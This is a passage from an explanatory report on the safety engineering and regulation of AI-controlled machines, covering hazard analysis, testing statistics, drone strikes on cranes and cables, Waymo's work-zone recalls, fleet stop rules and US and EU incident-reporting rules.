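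Google and DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%, and said they had given up some savings to keep the AI within narrow limits. The local check is the most valuable part of the design, because it still works if the AI or its network connection fails. But it can't detect a faulty thermometer that it shares with the AI. A separate temperature switch that turns on full cooling by itself would protect against that fault, and against overheating in the five minutes between instructions, when the room in the example above could warm by 5 °C.

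More recent work has the same basic structure. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller in a working data centre for about 2,000 hours. They reported that it cut cooling energy by 14% to 21% and never breached the safety limits. This result is encouraging, but a system that breached the limits once every four weeks on average would still have about a 5% chance of running for 2,000 hours without a breach.

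*GURU* extends the Simplex arrangement to several levels of control, using a rules engine to choose between learned agents and validated conventional programs. It also reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models to fill the most safety-critical roles in nuclear plants.

Handing control back to the conventional controller can also cause damage. If the AI has a valve 80% open and the conventional controller would set it to 20%, closing it that far at once could cause the pressure surge that the limits were meant to prevent. The conventional controller should start from the valve's current position and move it slowly. It also needs its own connection to the sensors, because losing the link to the AI is one of the most likely reasons it would have to take over.

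## Testing before release, and proving that a fix works

Geofences and runtime monitors can contain mistakes, so engineers have to check before release that the whole machine stays away from structures. They usually start with a hazard analysis of how the machine could cause a loss. They then run the software in simulation, inject faults, test the machine on a closed site, release the software to a small part of the fleet, and monitor it in service. Later stages resemble real operation more closely, but each test costs more.

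A company that fixes a fault has to repeat the same stages, usually in a hurry. In autumn 2026, Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, although the company had installed new software on all its vehicles in June to keep them out of freeway work zones.

### Hazard analysis of a drone under a cable

In many older methods of hazard analysis, engineers work out which part might break and what would follow. These methods help less when a drone climbs into a cable, because its motors, cameras and planner may all be working as designed. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which engineers examine commands instead. STPA treats an accident as a failure to control the machine properly, whether or not a part broke.

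The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a severed cable or an injured customer. A hazard is a state of the machine that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For a drone about to leave a backyard, one hazard is being closer to a cable than the distance it needs to stop. The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could create that hazard. STPA calls the results unsafe control actions, and they come in four types:

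| How the command goes wrong | Example for the drone |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | No order to stop as the drone nears the cable |
| The software gives it when it should not | An order to climb with a cable overhead |
| The timing or order is wrong | An order to climb before the drone has moved out from under the cable |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A sideways move that ends with one propeller still under the cable |

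Next, the analyst looks for reasons the software might do each of these things. For the climb, the reasons include the possible explanations for the strikes in Waco and Huntington Woods, such as a gap in the obstacle record, the lack of an upward-facing camera, or sideways drift during the delivery.

Engineers turn each unsafe command into a constraint. Here, the drone must not start to climb until it has measured clear space above it for at least its stopping distance, which was 4 m in the earlier example of a climb at 3 m/s. Engineers can test this by hanging a cable 3 m above a hovering drone. They can also use the constraint to find design faults before building the drone. For example, a drone with only downward-facing cameras cannot meet this constraint.

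STPA makes an analyst consider all four types of error, but the analyst still has to know that backyards contain cables.

### An adaptation for learned controllers

To use standard STPA, an analyst must be able to identify individual commands and the logic behind them. This is difficult if the controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The network turns sensor readings directly into control commands and has no separate part for handling trees.

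Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, therefore split the mission into phases and look for unsafe behaviour by experiment. They tested a simulated palm-sized quadcopter that had to deliver a package in a forest and stay at least 25 cm from obstacles. After 20 million training steps, they flew it past a tree 20 times at each of several wind speeds:

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
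| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

When three trees stood together in still air, the drone steered away too weakly and its success rate fell to 90%. In the 9 m/s wind, it sometimes steered too weakly and sometimes too hard. The 18 m/s wind was faster than the drone's speed limit of 15 m/s, so more training might not prevent all of the failures in that wind.

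The evidence is too weak to support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the controller is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in its training. A drone that failed one run in seven would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row. In still air, the drone also came closer than 25 cm to the tree, which broke one of the constraints the researchers had set, yet every run counted as a success.

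The sharp drop between 4.5 and 9 m/s is more useful because it indicates where to set an operating limit and what to train next. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training in stronger wind and a penalty for passing too close, but left the results for future work.

### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA is slow, and some engineers now have language models draft the analysis. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that limits how much the model can leave out. Its conventional code creates a blank entry for every pairing of a command with one of the four types of error, and the model has to either fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply.

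They then used STPA on the tool itself, which can invent safety standards or write constraints too vague to test. They derived 21 principles for writing an analysis and 8 for managing the tool, such as logging every call to the model. When they ran the tool on its own design, a pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 18 of the 21 writing principles and all 8 management principles. A weaker pair recovered 12 and 3. Giving a model the 21 principles as instructions raised its average safety score on a set of adversarial prompts from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it.

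These results show that the choice of model matters a great deal. They are weaker evidence that the analyses are right, because the recovery test compares the tool's output with a list made with the same method. Across models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system, but a long list can still omit the one that causes an accident. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings. A drone maker could test such a tool more rigorously by giving it a description of a drone written before a known accident and checking whether it lists the command that caused the accident.

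### Simulation and regression tests

A simulator can run thousands of climbs overnight, with cables of different heights and thicknesses against different backgrounds. But it can test only what its builders put in it. If they left out cables, no number of simulated climbs will show whether the machine would hit one.

Engineers can also test new software by replaying recorded sensor data through it. Replay is a good test of perception because the data is real. It is a poorer test of the planner, because once the new software steers differently from the old, the recording no longer shows what the sensors would measure. To continue the test, engineers have to simulate those measurements.

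Regression testing means running a library of old cases again after every change, to check that the new software still handles them. A company that adds a case after each accident or near miss builds up a demanding library. The cases most likely to expose a problem are often similar to the one engineers have just fixed. For example, if engineers make a robotaxi more reluctant to cross a line of cones, they also need to test what it does when a lorry has stopped in its lane and the only way round is through the cones.

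### Fault injection

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, such as a false height reading, a late image or a dead motor, and checking how the machine responds. If a lidar falsely indicates the ground on one flight in 10,000 and the software mishandles half of those readings, ordinary flying will reveal the problem about once in 20,000 flights. If engineers inject the false reading, each test has a one-in-two chance of revealing the problem, and ten tests in a row will all miss it only about one time in a thousand. A simulated false ground reading in cruise might have exposed the faulty software update at Pendleton before two drones fell.

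Senczyszyn and colleagues list faults for such tests, including random sensor noise, the loss of up to half the field of view, images up to five frames late, and motors that respond up to five time steps late. They report results only for wind and the arrangement of obstacles.

Developers should also test what a machine does when its view is blocked. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after a robotaxi collision. The robotaxi had followed a police officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Engineers can recreate this situation by deleting the officer from a few seconds of recorded data.

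The number of possible tests grows quickly. With 20 kinds of fault, five levels of severity and ten phases of flight, there are 1,000 tests of a single fault and 47,500 tests of two faults at once. A simulator can run all of them, but engineers can try only a few on a real drone, and the hazard analysis helps them choose which.

### What clean flights can prove

Closed-site trials use real cables and real wind without endangering anyone else's property, but they are few in number. If the chance of a strike on each flight is $p$, the chance of $n$ flights without one is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest strike rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, engineers set that chance to 5%:

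$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean climbs beneath a test cable, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the drone hits such a cable on fewer than 1% of climbs. Stronger claims need far more flights. The last column uses Amazon's figure of almost 6,000 deliveries a day:

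| Claim | Clean flights needed | Time at 6,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Under one strike in 1,000 flights | 3,000 | Half a day |
| Under one in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50 days |
| Under one in a million | 3 million | 500 days |

A single strike during the count raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. The last claim would then take about 790 days.

Aviation targets can be even stricter. For a drone on a search mission, Giacomossi and colleagues adopt a target of less than one uncontrolled crash in 10 million flight hours. Showing by test flights that a drone meets this target would take 30 million hours without such a crash. If each delivery flight lasts ten minutes, Amazon's drones fly about 1,000 hours a day and would need 82 years to reach that total. Giacomossi and colleagues instead calculate the crash rate from assumed failure rates of the parts, so the accuracy of their result depends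 on those assumptions.

Fault injection can reduce the number of test flights needed. If flight logs show that a lidar fault occurs once in 10,000 flights, and the software handles the fault correctly in 300 injected tests, then that fault should cause a crash on fewer than one flight in a million. The 300 tests replace 3 million flights, but only for that fault and only if the injected fault resembles the real one.

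The $3/n$ rule also assumes that the machine stays the same and that every flight tests the hazard in question. New software restarts the count for whatever it affects. If Amazon updated its drones every month, each version would make about 180,000 flights, enough to show a rate below one strike in 60,000. Flights over open lawns don't test whether a drone avoids cables. If only one backyard in 50 has a cable near the drone's path, 3 million flights include 60,000 tests of cable avoidance.

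### A rough strike rate for the MK30

Five MK30 strikes on fixed structures outside test sites are publicly known: two on the crane in Tolleson, one each on cables in Waco and Huntington Woods, and one on the apartment building in Richardson. Amazon says it made hundreds of thousands of deliveries in 2026, but the total since the first of these strikes is unclear. If it is between 200,000 and one million, the rate is one known strike per 40,000 to 200,000 deliveries.

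One in 100,000 is therefore a reasonable guess only at the order of magnitude. With just five events, the long-run average could be anywhere from about 2 to 12. The two strikes in Tolleson had the same cause, so the five events had four separate causes. Minor strikes may have gone unreported, and nobody outside Amazon knows how many flights passed near a cable or how many flights each software version made.

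At 6,000 deliveries a day, a rate of one in 100,000 would mean a strike every 17 days, which is more often than strikes have been publicly reported. Amazon has probably reached that volume only recently, since a full year at 6,000 a day would be over two million deliveries. The drones may also have become safer. But even one strike in 200,000 deliveries would be five times the one-in-a-million level.

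### Limited release and monitoring

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a small part of the fleet first. But strikes are too rare to give timely warning. Suppose an update raised the strike rate from one in 100,000 flights to one in 10,000. If Amazon tried it on 5% of its flights, or 300 a day, the company would need 100 days to have a 95% chance of seeing even one strike.

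Near misses give an earlier warning. If drones pass within a metre of a cable 100 times for every strike, a group of that size would have about one near miss every three days with the old software and three a day with the new software. Engineers would notice the difference within a few days.

A drone that does not detect a cable will not record a near miss with it, and the same problem arises when a robotaxi fails to recognise a work zone. The company operating the machine therefore needs a source of information that does not depend on the machine's perception. Waymo, for instance, could compare its vehicles' recorded positions with highway agencies' lists of closed lanes, and use reports from road crews, passengers and police.

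### Waymo's freeway work zones

More than once in 2026, Waymo had to fix how its robotaxis responded to freeway closures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and later amended in July, describes the events up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the autumn events, based on their recall documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
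|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six vehicles drive past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles drive between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, 26E035, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
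| 16 June | Waymo starts to install new software |
| 25 June | Freeway service starts to resume |
| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation have the new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles |

According to Waymo, none of the 11 autumn events involved a collision or an injury. They were near misses, but a work zone contains barriers and machinery as well as workers.

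In the June recall, Waymo attributed the problem to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failure to recognise the work zone, or both. The first would be a planner error similar to the one behind the utility pole crash in Phoenix, and the second would be a perception error. Waymo left the cause field blank, so the filing does not establish that an AI error was responsible.

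The new software was supposed to recognise work zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the vehicle when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down was a sensible addition, since Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said that his car sped up as it entered the work zone, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. But the vehicle slows down only if the software detects a possible work zone.

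A Waymo spokesperson called the November recalls voluntary and "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company told Reuters that a vehicle may enter a closed lane in unusual circumstances, and that it was still working on a remedy. It is keeping its driverless service off freeways until the remedy is ready. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had already barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, pointed out that the November incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

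The department is right that the June fix was not sufficient, but it may still have helped. The two recalls list 13 entries in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn, almost the same daily rate. Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its vehicles drove or how many closures they passed. If freeway mileage had tripled between the two periods, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 73%. The comparison is rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and mentioned "other events" in its June filing without counting them.

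No events were reported in the 94 days between the end of the update and October 1, so an engineer who reviewed the fix in September might have concluded that it worked. The reason for this gap is not clear from the published accounts. The vehicles may have met few difficult closures over the summer, or a later release may have undone part of the improvement, which regression tests should catch. Waymo may also have started using freeways with different layouts, or the recall may have left out earlier events.

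The entries came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. As with drones that share software, if one vehicle misreads a layout of cones, the next probably will too. If 1,000 robotaxis pass the same well-marked closure without trouble, Waymo has learned about only one closure, so the $n$ in the $3/n$ rule should be the number of different closures, not the number of vehicles or miles. When entries cluster, an alert after the first could also divert the vehicles behind it.

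Waymo started to install the June fix 29 days after the seven entries in May, which left little time to try it on many real closures. The filing says that the software would "improve" recognition but gives no target, so outsiders cannot tell whether 11 entries in 40 days was worse than Waymo expected. A target set before release, such as fewer than one entry per 1,000 closures, would have given Waymo and the regulator something to check the results against.

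Waymo has had this trouble with other fixes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company wrote that all affected vehicles had received software to stop them from driving on while a school bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether that update had failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update. A Waymo vehicle also hit a car park's barrier arm months after the update for gates and chains. Fixes that work rarely make the news, so these cases do not show that most of Waymo's fixes fail.

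Waymo also says that its vehicles cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether this fix works. Closed lanes are a tiny part of all driving, so the overall injury rate would be nearly the same whether the vehicles handled them well or badly.

Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. This is a good way to gather the missing evidence, because a specialist can take over before the vehicle enters a closed lane, and Waymo can count each takeover as a failure unless a replay shows that the vehicle would have stayed out. To show with 95% confidence that vehicles enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, the test vehicles would have to pass 3,000 different closures without a failure. At 20 new closures a night, that would take 150 nights.

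## Supervision, incident reporting and regulation

A specialist behind the wheel of a test car watches one vehicle, but in normal service one person may have to watch many. Only the company or a regulator can stop the whole fleet.

### What one supervisor can notice in time

Suppose a supervisor has 20 drones on a screen and looks at each for three seconds, so a full round takes a minute. If one drone is two seconds from hitting a cable, there is only about a one in 12 chance that the supervisor will look at it in that time. Even then, the supervisor will hardly have time to recognise the cable and send a command.

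Alarms let a supervisor ignore the machines that are running normally, but several alarms can compete for attention. Suppose each machine raises one alarm an hour at random, and an alarm takes two minutes to deal with on average. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s$$

where $s$ is the average handling time and $\rho$ is the share of the time that the supervisor is busy.

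| Machines | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |

Increasing the number of machines from 20 to 27 more than quadruples the wait. The formula also assumes that alarms are independent. If a cell tower outage forces seven drones to land at once, the last one to get attention waits 12 minutes and has already landed by then.

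Supervisors are therefore most useful for problems that develop over minutes, such as a robotaxi driving between cones or a second drone about to take off towards a crane.

### A stop rule for a fleet

The nine minutes between the two strikes in Tolleson gave a person enough time to act, but only if the company had already decided what to do. A stop rule specifies in advance which signal halts flights, which flights it halts and who may restart them.

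The earliest signal in Tolleson was probably the loss of contact with the first drone. Its recording ended at 09:49:03, 99 seconds after it left the base, according to NTSB Reports (2025). If its live link failed at the same moment, software could have raised an alarm 30 seconds later. The crane operator felt the impact and stopped work, but the NTSB mentions no call to Amazon before the second strike.

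Blocking new orders would not have been enough. The first drone spent almost 23 minutes between activation and departure. If the second took as long, it was already preparing for its flight when the first one hit the crane. The rule therefore has to cover every drone still on the ground:

| Part of the rule | What happens | Time in Tolleson |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | An airborne drone is out of contact for 30 seconds | 09:49:33 |
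| Immediate hold | Software blocks all departures from the base and steers airborne drones half a mile clear of the last known position | Almost seven minutes before the second departure |
| Release | A supervisor sends someone to the last known position and lifts the hold once the cause is clear | Perhaps 15 minutes later |
| Wider stop | A second unexplained loss at another base on the same day halts departures of all drones with the same software | Not needed |

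Software should impose the hold, because a busy supervisor might take several minutes to respond to the alarm, but only a person should lift it. Holding flights unnecessarily delays some parcels, while releasing them too early can result in a lost drone and a damaged structure.

False alarms would cause little disruption. If one flight in 2,000 lost contact for 30 seconds for a harmless reason, a base with Tolleson's maximum of 469 flights a day would have a false alarm about every four days. A 15-minute hold would delay about 11 departures.

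The drones already in the air should not all make emergency landings, because each landing has its own risk. If a crane caused the problem, they can fly around it.

Amazon told Reuters the day after the strikes that it had paused its drone flights in Arizona, Shepardson reported. Any rule Amazon had on the morning of the strikes did not prevent the second departure.

Robotaxis need a similar rule for places. When one vehicle enters a closed lane, the software should close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet until a person has checked it. Three Waymo vehicles drove into the same construction zone on 5 November 2026 (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). This rule might have kept two of them out if they arrived more than a minute or so apart.

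### Remote operators who hit things

AI-controlled machines can still hit structures after a person takes control. Two Tesla robotaxis in Austin, Texas, did so while remote operators were driving them, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025, the safety monitor in one car asked for help. A remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers.

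Remote drivers see the road through cameras and a radio link. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late and the driver takes a second to react, a car at 9 mph travels more than 5 m before it starts to brake. It is unclear whether delay played a part in Austin, or whether the cars' own collision avoidance stayed active during remote driving.

Most other robotaxi companies have remote staff advise the driving software instead of steering the car themselves. This keeps the car's own checks in place, but the advice can still be wrong. If the union's account of the Rio Tinto collision is right, the controllers there sent a command to the wrong train, though they never drove one.

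A runtime monitor can check commands from a car's remote operator just as it checks the AI's. But the car may need help because its software has detected an obstacle that isn't there, so the operator sometimes has to overrule the monitor. A low speed limit makes overruling it safer. At 2 mph, a car has about a twentieth of the kinetic energy it has at 9 mph, so a mistake is more likely to leave a scratch than to knock down a fence.

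Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold parts of its crash reports as confidential. The public learned of the operators' role in these two crashes only when the fuller text came out, months after the first crash.

### Drone damage and the $500 threshold

The FAA's rule for small drones, eCFR's *§ 107.9 Safety event reporting*, uses the same $500 threshold that the agency gave after the Michigan crash. The pilot must file a report within 10 days if the repair costs more than $500.

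That rule applies to drones under 55 pounds, while the MK30 weighs almost 80 pounds and flew in Tolleson under Part 135, a set of FAA rules for commercial air carriers. Amazon's duty to report may therefore come from the conditions of its own FAA exemption. If those conditions use the same threshold, they exclude some of the damage that matters most to the people affected:

| Event | Physical damage to property | Report required at $500? |
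|---|---|---|
| Crane strikes in Tolleson | Paint marks | Only if cleaning and inspection count as repairs and cost more than $500 |
| Severed cable in Waco | One household internet line | Depends on the repair bill |
| Power outage in Browns Plains, if it had happened in the US | None that was permanent | Probably not, despite at least 2,200 customer-hours without power |

The threshold is based on the cost of repairs, regardless of how many people lose a service. A drone that cuts off a street's internet by pulling out a connector could cause less than $500 of damage.

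The FAA chose the threshold to exclude minor accidents. Commenters had objected that an earlier proposal to require reports of any damage was too broad, according to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.9 Accident Reporting*. That objection is reasonable for hobby-sized drones that scratch fences, but weaker for a large delivery company. Even without a threshold, Amazon would have to report only about 22 strikes a year at its current volume, assuming the rough rate of one strike per 100,000 flights estimated earlier.

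### Why the NTSB investigated Tolleson but not Waco

The NTSB's rules help explain why it investigated the two strikes that left paint on a crane but not the one that severed a cable.

Until 2022, a drone crash without a death or serious injury counted as an accident only if the drone weighed at least 300 pounds and suffered substantial damage. In the Federal Register's *Amendment to the Definition of Unmanned Aircraft Accident* (2021), the NTSB proposed replacing the weight limit with a test of whether the drone had an airworthiness certificate or approval. It argued that a badly damaged delivery drone could reveal a safety problem whatever its weight, and it adopted the change in 2022.

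Both versions count harm to people and damage to the aircraft, but not damage to anything the aircraft hits. In principle, a drone could black out a suburb without the event counting as an "accident", if nobody was hurt and the drone stayed in good condition. The drones in Tolleson were badly damaged, while the one in Waco had some propeller damage and landed under control.

The definition may be only part of the explanation, because the NTSB labelled both Tolleson strikes incidents, not accidents. Two strikes on the same object within minutes also suggested a shared fault, which is a good reason to investigate. But the Waco strike deserved more attention than it got, because a drone hit another overhead cable in Michigan a year later. A published account of the Waco strike could have shown whether the drone lacked an upward-facing camera or had failed to recognise the cable. WXYZ reported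 that the NTSB had not yet decided whether to investigate the Michigan crash on the Monday after it happened.

The board could handle more of these cases if it didn't fully investigate each one. It could instead ask the operator for the obstacle record, the list of detected objects and the flight path, and publish a two-page summary.

### The rules for robotaxis

US reporting rules cover damage by robotaxis more thoroughly. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies must report a crash on a publicly accessible road if the automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The report is due within five days if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opened, or a vehicle needed towing. Other crashes with only property damage go into a monthly report.

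Damage above $1,000 is always reportable. Smaller damage is reportable if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. A scratch to a barrier arm must therefore be reported if a robotaxi caused it, but might not be if a drone did. Late or incomplete reports can bring fines of up to $27,874 a day.

NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Companies no longer have to report damage under $1,000 when another vehicle hits theirs and there are no other serious consequences, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The change removes little information about infrastructure, since companies must still report strikes on objects.

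But the order still misses several kinds of event:

- Waymo's closed-lane entries in the autumn did not have to appear in the crash reports, because the cars hit nothing.
- A robotaxi that blocks a tram line causes a loss of service but no crash.
- A car with driver assistance, where a person must keep watching the road, can knock down a utility pole without a report if nobody needs hospital treatment, no airbag opens and no pedestrian or cyclist is hit.
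- If a remote operator has been driving for more than 30 seconds, the automated system may no longer count as engaged, and the crash may fall outside the order.

NHTSA could close the last reporting gap by treating remote driving as part of the automated system. The two crashes in Austin show that the gap matters, although Tesla reported both.

The order expires three years after its date of issue, in April 2028, unless NHTSA renews it. No similar federal order covers warehouse robots.

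### Recalls and the California ban

NHTSA's main power over a faulty robotaxi is the recall. The agency can investigate, demand information and order a recall, although companies usually file one themselves. Property damage can be enough to prompt a recall, as Waymo's recall after the utility pole crash shows. But a recall does not automatically take vehicles off the road. When Waymo filed its second freeway recall on 19 November 2026, it had no remedy ready, and its driverless cars were staying off freeways for reasons other than the recall.

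One was an order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. On 5 November, the three Waymo vehicles entered the construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A video shows an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state.

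The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars kept entering zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". It stopped commercial freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority outside California, so Waymo itself decided to stop the rides in the other states.

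The ban was justified even though no vehicle had hit anything, because the entries had continued after Waymo's first fix and a later one could have hit a worker or a machine. The order was also narrow, since Waymo could keep driving on city streets and test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The state acted six days after the Burlingame entries. After the May entries, Waymo had restricted freeway driving the next day, though it took 21 days to decide on a recall and another 21 to finish installing the software. In November, it was slower to stop freeway driving. If the dates in the recall documents are right, three more closed-lane events happened on 9 November, and stopping freeway driving after the Burlingame entries would have prevented them.

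The ban's weakness is the condition for lifting it. Waymo must first show that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, CBS News reported. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes the requirement as "sufficient evidence". Neither account gives a number of closures that the vehicles must pass or a maximum failure rate. If the DMV published such a standard, Waymo would know what to aim for, and others could judge whether the department had lifted the ban too early.

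### Part 108

The FAA has so far approved most drone flights beyond the operator's sight through waivers and exemptions for individual companies. Part 108, a proposed rule, would replace much of this with general requirements. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. The rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there in early December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

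The text may not change much. Pete Meachum, the Department of Transportation's chief of staff, said the public version was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

According to NAAA, a trade association for crop-spraying pilots, the proposal limits most flights to 400 ft above the ground, but in uncontrolled airspace a drone within 400 ft of a structure could fly up to 400 ft above the structure's top. This would help a drone clear a tall crane if its operator knew about the crane.

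Operators would also have to use detect-and-avoid systems. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes these as systems for avoiding crewed aircraft and other drones, and mentions no similar duty to detect cranes or cables. As described, the requirement could be met by a drone that still flies into a cable as the one in Michigan did.

This omission matters more for large drones. The proposal allows drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds to fly at up to 87 knots. A drone at both limits has about 600 kJ of kinetic energy, 83 times as much as an MK30 at 20 m/s.

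Under the proposal's one provision specific to infrastructure, drones within 50 ft of power lines, railways or pipelines could have right of way over crewed aircraft if the structure's owner approves, according to Ernst's *The Fine Print of Part 108*. Ernst, who writes for a trade publication about drones in the energy industry, objects that private companies should not decide who has right of way. But the owner's approval could also help protect the structure. Given the distances calculated earlier for reaction, braking, position error and wind, a drone that turned towards a power line from 50 ft away could stop in time only at speeds below about 6.5 m/s (15 mph), and a utility could make that speed limit a condition of its approval.

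Manufacturers would themselves declare that their drones meet FAA-accepted industry standards. Ernst asks who would check those declarations and warns that the companies might help to write the standards. After the Norwegian harbour crash, investigators advised buyers not to rely on a supplier's declaration alone, which supports his concern. Declarations would be more reliable if a standard required drones to detect a 10 mm cable above them and the test results were open to inspection.

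The proposal would also change who supervises flights. Companies would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators and decide how to train them. None of these staff would need an FAA pilot certificate. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry groups complained that coordinators could give only high-level commands and could not fly the drone by hand. Manual control would rarely help a drone that is two seconds from a cable, and the crashes in Austin show that it can cause damage. It would be more useful when a drone is hovering safely but cannot find a place to land. The most valuable command for a fleet is to stop all departures, which is a high-level command.

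The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, used the Tolleson strikes to argue for caution. It told the FAA that the strikes seemed to indicate that "a systemic problem exists", FLYING reported. The strikes support a rule on shared obstacle data and fleet stops. They provide less evidence about right of way between drones and aircraft, which took up more than half of the public comments, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

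### European rules

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk AI systems have to report the property harm within 15 days and the infrastructure disruption within two days.

However, the Act's critical infrastructure category covers AI that helps to run infrastructure, not machines that might hit it. An AI system is in this category if it is a safety component in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that protects a power grid from overload could fall into this category, but a delivery drone that lands on the grid's lines would not. The Act also leaves most requirements for AI in aircraft, cars and trains to separate laws for those vehicles.

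A blackout like the one in Browns Plains would probably not meet the infrastructure definition, because the power came back within hours, so the disruption was reversible.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the incident reports are unlikely to contain much information about damage by autonomous machines.

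The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more relevant to warehouse robots. It excludes aircraft, trains and ordinary road vehicles. It mainly aims to protect people, but it also covers property where appropriate. An autonomous mobile machine must have a function that lets a supervisor receive information from it, stop it remotely or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run if this function is inactive.

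The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. After a collision like the one in Erith, such data could help investigators find out whether the robots' positions had been calculated wrongly or a safety check had failed. The regulation would not cover Ocado's British warehouses, because Great Britain has its own rules.

### Who pays

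To be compensated in the US, the owner of a damaged crane or cable usually has to show that the operator was negligent or the machine was defective, unless the operator pays voluntarily, as Amazon did in Waco. A court can order the operator to hand over its logs, but a lawsuit makes little sense over a $400 cable.

An operator may be unable to pay for larger losses. California requires companies that test or deploy driverless cars to show they can cover $5 million in damages. This is enough to replace almost any pole or gate, but a major fire can cost far more.

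US courts generally do not compensate people for purely financial losses caused by damage to someone else's property. A shop that has to close because a drone cut power to its street may therefore have no claim against the drone's operator.

A new EU directive on product liability covers products, including software, sold after 9 December 2026. A person whose garage is damaged can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still show that the product was defective. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, such as a crane or a utility's power line. Owners of such property have to rely on national law or a contract.

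Cities or utilities could set a price for lost service in advance, as a condition of local agreements. At $10 per customer-hour, the outage in Browns Plains would have cost Wing at least $22,000. That price would be enough for the drone in the earlier landing example to land in the trees instead of on the grass under the power line.

### How strict the rules should be

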